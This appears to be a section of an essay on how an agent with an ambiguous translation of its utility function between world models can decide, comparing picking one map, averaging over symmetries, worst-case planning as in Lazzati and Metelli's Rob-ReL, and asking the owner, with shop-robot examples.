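Goldreich (2025) notes that any graph can be made asymmetric by changing a small proportion of all its possible connections. An agent could therefore find no symmetries in its model only because of a few small irregularities. *Approximate Network Symmetry* (2020) points out that a network with no exact symmetry counts as having none at all under the usual measures, even if it looks almost symmetric.

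Suppose the two-room robot's thermometer flickers between 20 and 21 degrees, reading 20 in room A 51% of the time and in room B 49% of the time. Swapping the rooms is then no longer a symmetry, so only one translation preserves the structure exactly. With perfect information, de Blanc's score would be 0 for the correct map and about 0.005 bits for the swapped one, while the map that blurs the two rooms together would score about 8 bits.

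The robot has to estimate the readings of its new states from experience, and chance variation can easily outweigh such a small difference. The chance that the swapped map gets the better score depends on how many independent readings the robot takes in each room:

| Readings in each room | Chance of choosing the swapped map |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

If the difference between the rooms were half as large, the robot would need about four times as many readings to be equally reliable.

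How much utility a mistake loses depends on the utilities of the rooms, not on how close the scores are. With utilities of 1 for room A and 0 for room B, the swapped map sends the robot to the worst room instead of the best, and after 100 readings the average loss is 0.39. If room B had a utility of 0.99, the robot would make the same mistake just as often, but its average loss would be only 0.004.

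## What an agent should do when several translations remain

An agent may use all its evidence and still have two maps that fit equally well. Suppose a robot stocks a shop with two shelves, A and B, which are identical in its model. Customers can see only shelf A, so filling A has utility 1 and filling B has utility 0, but the robot's model does not include customers. Splitting the goods evenly has utility 0.6, because a half-full display sells slightly more than half as much as a full one. The robot then gets a new model that calls the shelves 1 and 2, and it has no evidence about which is A.

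| Option | Utility if 1 is A | Utility if 2 is A | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill shelf 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fill shelf 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half-fill both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The robot can pick one map and keep to it, average the utilities the maps give, choose the action that does best under the less favourable map, or ask the shop's owner. These responses rest on different assumptions about why the shelves look alike.

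### Picking one map and keeping it

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing an option because we prefer it from picking one when our reasons are balanced. According to Pettigrew's review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, our reasons can be balanced either because the differences between the options are irrelevant or because we don't know what they are. A shopper facing a row of soup cans knows the differences don't matter. The robot knows one shelf is better but not which one, so it earns 0.5 on average if it picks a map at random.

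If customers could see both shelves, filling either one would be worth 1, and the robot would be in the shopper's position. Swapping the shelves would leave its utility function unchanged, so the robot could pick either one and lose nothing. If half-empty shelves put customers off, so that two of them are still worth only 0.6, half-filling both would be a mistake, because it would lose 0.4.

Ullmann-Margalit later stressed that a choice counts as picking when the reasons are balanced, even if the decision is significant. People often handle such cases with a standing rule, such as always taking the left-hand can. The robot can do the same by storing one map and using it every day.

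Keeping to the same map matters when a task takes more than one day. Suppose the robot has to repair shelf A before the shop opens, and the repair takes two days. If it picks a map once, it repairs the right shelf half the time. If it picks again each morning and goes to whichever shelf that map pairs with A, it repairs the right shelf only a quarter of the time, and half the time it leaves two repairs unfinished.

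Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, describes a case where picking afresh leads to a sure loss. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and someone called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, meaning there is no fact for Alpha to discover. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers to give Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha pays about a hundred now, which Alpha would otherwise spend on a party. If Alpha invests, the broker will later offer to cancel the deal and return half of Alpha's payment.

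| Alpha's course of action | Utility if Omega is Alpha | Utility if Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest and keep the deal | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |
| Invest, then cancel | 5 | −95 |

Investing is best if Omega is Alpha, and cancelling is best if he is not. If Alpha picks an interpretation at random each time, he will invest and then cancel in a quarter of cases, which leaves him 5 worse off than if he had refused, whether or not Omega is Alpha. Williams's solution is for Alpha to rule out, after each action, the interpretations under which that action was not the best one, and to pick only among the rest from then on.

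Adam Elga raised an objection to this rule that also applies to the robot. Suppose the owner offers a bonus of 0.01 if the robot waits until after lunch, and the robot knows that it will then pick a map at random. Under either map, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51, whereas filling the correct shelf now is worth 1. So the robot refuses the bonus, although whichever shelf it fills, it would have done better to fill that same shelf after lunch.

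One reply is that the robot can decide now which shelf it will fill after lunch, which makes waiting worth 1.01 under the map it has picked. Williams accepts this for simple cases but points out that people cannot plan for every contingency. This is less of a problem for a machine, because a stored map settles all later choices without a separate plan for each.

Keeping one map concentrates the risk. If the robot fills a shelf on each of ten days and no day's work depends on another's, it earns 5 on average whether it keeps one map or picks again each day. But if it keeps one map, it earns either 10 or nothing, whereas if it picks again each day, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of earning nothing.

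A more serious objection is that picking a map rules out good compromises. Half-filling both shelves is not the best option under either map, so a robot that acts on just one map will never do it. It gives up a guaranteed 0.6 for an average of 0.5. Williams accepts this consequence and describes the theory as opposed to compromise. The defence is that when there is no fact about which interpretation is right, it makes no sense to say that a pick has an even chance of being right, so there is no average of 0.5 to compare with 0.6. That may be reasonable for Alpha, but it does not apply to the robot, because customers can see only one of the shelves and so there is a fact about which map is right.

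### Averaging the translated utilities

If the symmetry exists only in the model, the robot can treat the choice of map as ordinary uncertainty. It gives each map a probability of one half and maximises expected utility, so it half-fills both shelves.

For a model with n symmetries, the averaged utility of a state s is

Ū(s) = (1/n) Σ U(σ(s)),

where the sum runs over all the symmetries σ. The result is always invariant. To see why, replace s with τ(s), where τ is any symmetry. The terms of the sum become U(σ(τ(s))). As σ runs through all the symmetries, so does the combination of τ followed by σ, and each one occurs exactly once. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, and Ū(τ(s)) = Ū(s).

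Averaging gives each state the mean utility of the states in its orbit. The half-and-half arrangement keeps its utility of 0.6 because swapping the shelves doesn't change it, while the two arrangements with one full shelf each get their mean, 0.5.

Averaging erases a goal that depends entirely on differences within an orbit. On the ring of six cells, for example, averaging "be at cell 3" over the rotations gives every cell a utility of 1/6, so the agent has no reason to move.

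The agent can avoid this by translating its belief about where it is along with its goal, and averaging the values of plans instead of cells. This works because the same walk then reaches the goal under all six maps.

Even then, the agent should not replace its goal with the average. Suppose the robot in the shop deletes its two maps and keeps only the averaged utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If the owner later offers to point out shelf A, the robot will see no value in the offer, because learning which shelf is A would not change the averaged utilities. If the robot instead keeps both maps and averages only when it has to act, it can see that learning this would raise its utility from 0.6 to 1.

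Philosophers discuss a similar problem about moral uncertainty. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* considers a decision-maker who gives some credence to each of several moral theories. Averaging over the theories is difficult if they don't measure value on a common scale. Translations related by a symmetry don't have this problem, because they differ only in which states get which utilities.

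Gustafsson discusses an alternative, My Favourite Theory, under which an agent follows the theory it has most credence in. With two equally likely maps, the robot has no favourite, and Gustafsson and Torpman had to add rules for such ties. If slight evidence raised the probability of one map to 0.55, following that map would score 0.55 on average, still less than the compromise. Under averaging, the robot should fill a single shelf only when the probability of one map exceeds 0.6.

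Averaging over the maps requires a probability for each one. When the symmetry is exact and the robot has no other evidence, equal probabilities are the only ones that do not depend on how someone has labelled the shelves. The right probabilities may be much less clear when two maps are only nearly tied.

### Planning for the least favourable map

An agent without probabilities can compare options by their worst outcomes. In the original example, this also leads the robot to half-fill both shelves, since that guarantees 0.6 and filling either shelf guarantees nothing.

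The two methods lead to different choices if a half-full display sells badly and the compromise is worth only 0.4. An agent that averages should then fill one shelf, for an expected utility of 0.5, while an agent that follows the worst-case rule should still half-fill both.

But they agree again if the robot can toss a coin. Filling shelf 1 on heads and shelf 2 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 under either map, which is better than 0.4. Randomizing also makes them agree whenever there are finitely many symmetries and each turns every option into another option. The agent can take any plan, draw a symmetry at random, and carry out the plan as rearranged by that symmetry. The expected utility under every map is then the original plan's average over all the maps. No plan can guarantee more than its own average, because the lowest of several numbers is never above their average. So the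 best guarantee equals the best average.

This guarantee covers expected utility before the coin lands. Once it lands, the robot fills one shelf, and the utility is either 1 or 0. An owner who must avoid an empty display might therefore still prefer a certain 0.4. However, if the utilities already reflect the owner's attitude to gambles, choosing the 0.4 because it is certain counts the risk twice.

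Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the worst-case approach for agents that learn rewards from data. They call the set of rewards that fit the data the feasible set. Most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from this set and act as if it were the true one, much like a robot that picks a map. Lazzati and Metelli instead define a loss for each possible reward r and each decision x. If the decision is a policy, the loss is usually the best return possible under r minus the return that x gets. They then choose the decision whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest:

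choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all feasible r.

They call the resulting loss the uninformativeness of the data, because it measures how badly things can still go when the agent makes the best use of what it knows. For the robot in the shop, this loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

This gives more detail than testing whether all the candidates lead to the same decision. Suppose one reward gives action 1 a value of 1 and action 2 a value of 0, while the other gives them 0.9 and 1. The best action differs, but always taking action 1 loses at most 0.1. The best mixture takes action 1 ten times out of eleven and loses at most about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that mixing the two actions equally would be better than always taking action 1, but an equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward.

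One of their examples is nearly the same as the shelf example. One reward gives the first action 1 and the second action 0, another reward reverses those values, and both give a third action 0.5. The third action has the smallest worst-case loss, although neither reward ranks it first. A method that has to commit to one feasible reward can therefore miss the safest decision.

The Rob-ReL algorithm handles the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another, using demonstrations and comparisons of behaviour. It finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m across all feasible rewards, and returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is at most (M − m)/2 from the true difference.

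Rob-ReL has to estimate M and m because it works with finite data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes, its error exceeds the best possible worst-case error by at most a chosen amount ε. The data and computing steps this requires grow polynomially with the size of the problem. Halving ε roughly quadruples their bound on the number of samples. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the constraints from the data by some margin.

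A simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle in its lanes illustrates the method. A person called Alice values the three objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by up to 0.82, while an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

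Since the range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which policy Alice preferred. In such a case, the possible error is perhaps more useful than the estimate, because only the possible error shows whether the choice matters. In the shop, the difference between filling shelf 1 and filling shelf 2 is either 1 or −1, so the midpoint is 0 and the possible error is 1. If customers could see both shelves, the midpoint would still be 0, but the possible error would be 0 too. Neither number is a recommendation, however. Rob-ReL compares two given policies, so it would not discover that half-filling both shelves is an option.

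The worst-case approach can also be too cautious. If the robot were 99% sure that shelf 1 is A, filling it would be worth 0.99 on average, but the worst-case rule would still have the robot half-fill both shelves for a value of 0.6. Lazzati and Metelli reply that their method is for cases where the agent knows which rewards are feasible but has no probabilities for them. That is a good reason for caution when the maps are nearly tied for unclear reasons, but a weaker one when the symmetry is exact, because the symmetry itself supports equal probabilities.

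### Asking someone who knows

If the owner can point to shelf A, the robot can fill it and earn 1. The most it should pay for the answer is the difference between this and what it could earn on average without asking:

| Situation | Best average without asking | With a correct answer | Most the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shelf matters, compromise worth 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| One shelf matters, compromise worth 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
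| Either shelf will do | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These figures are for a single day. If the robot can remember which shelf is which, a correct answer in the first situation would gain it 12 over thirty days. If the owner is right only 80% of the time, following the answer earns 0.8 per day on average, which is only 0.2 more than half-filling both shelves. If the owner is right no more than 60% of the time, the robot does at least as well by half-filling both.

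With more shelves, an agent can undervalue its first question. Suppose there are eight shelves, customers can see only one, and goods spread over more than one shelf are worth nothing. If the robot guesses, it finds the right shelf with probability 1/8. A yes-or-no question that halves the candidates raises this to 1/4, a second raises it to 1/2, and a third makes it certain. If finding the right shelf is worth 1 and each question subtracts 0.2, the first question alone is not worth asking, because it adds only 0.125. But all three together add 0.875 and subtract 0.6, so the robot should consider the whole series before deciding whether to start.

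Watching what people do cannot always replace asking them, because behaviour alone can leave too much ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate found for agents that do not discount exponentially.

The best time to ask the programmer may be before the agent starts work. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a utility function for one model and have it translated automatically into many other possible models before turning the agent on. The programmer could then resolve any ambiguous translations.

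An agent that asks which map is right assumes that one of them is and that someone knows which. Alpha cannot solve his problem by asking, because nobody knows whether Omega will be Alpha. The robot's owner might reply that either shelf will do. If the robot had been unsure, that reply is still useful, because the robot can then fill one shelf and get 1 instead of settling for 0.6.

If the robot cannot ask, it has to judge how likely it is that the shelves are interchangeable. Let r be the probability that customers can see both. Filling one shelf at random earns 1 with probability r and 0.5 on average otherwise, for an overall average of 0.5 + 0.5r. This is more than the 0.6 from half-filling both shelves when r is above 0.2, so a robot that believes r is above 0.2 does better on average by picking one shelf. A robot that wants to guarantee as much as possible should still half-fill both.
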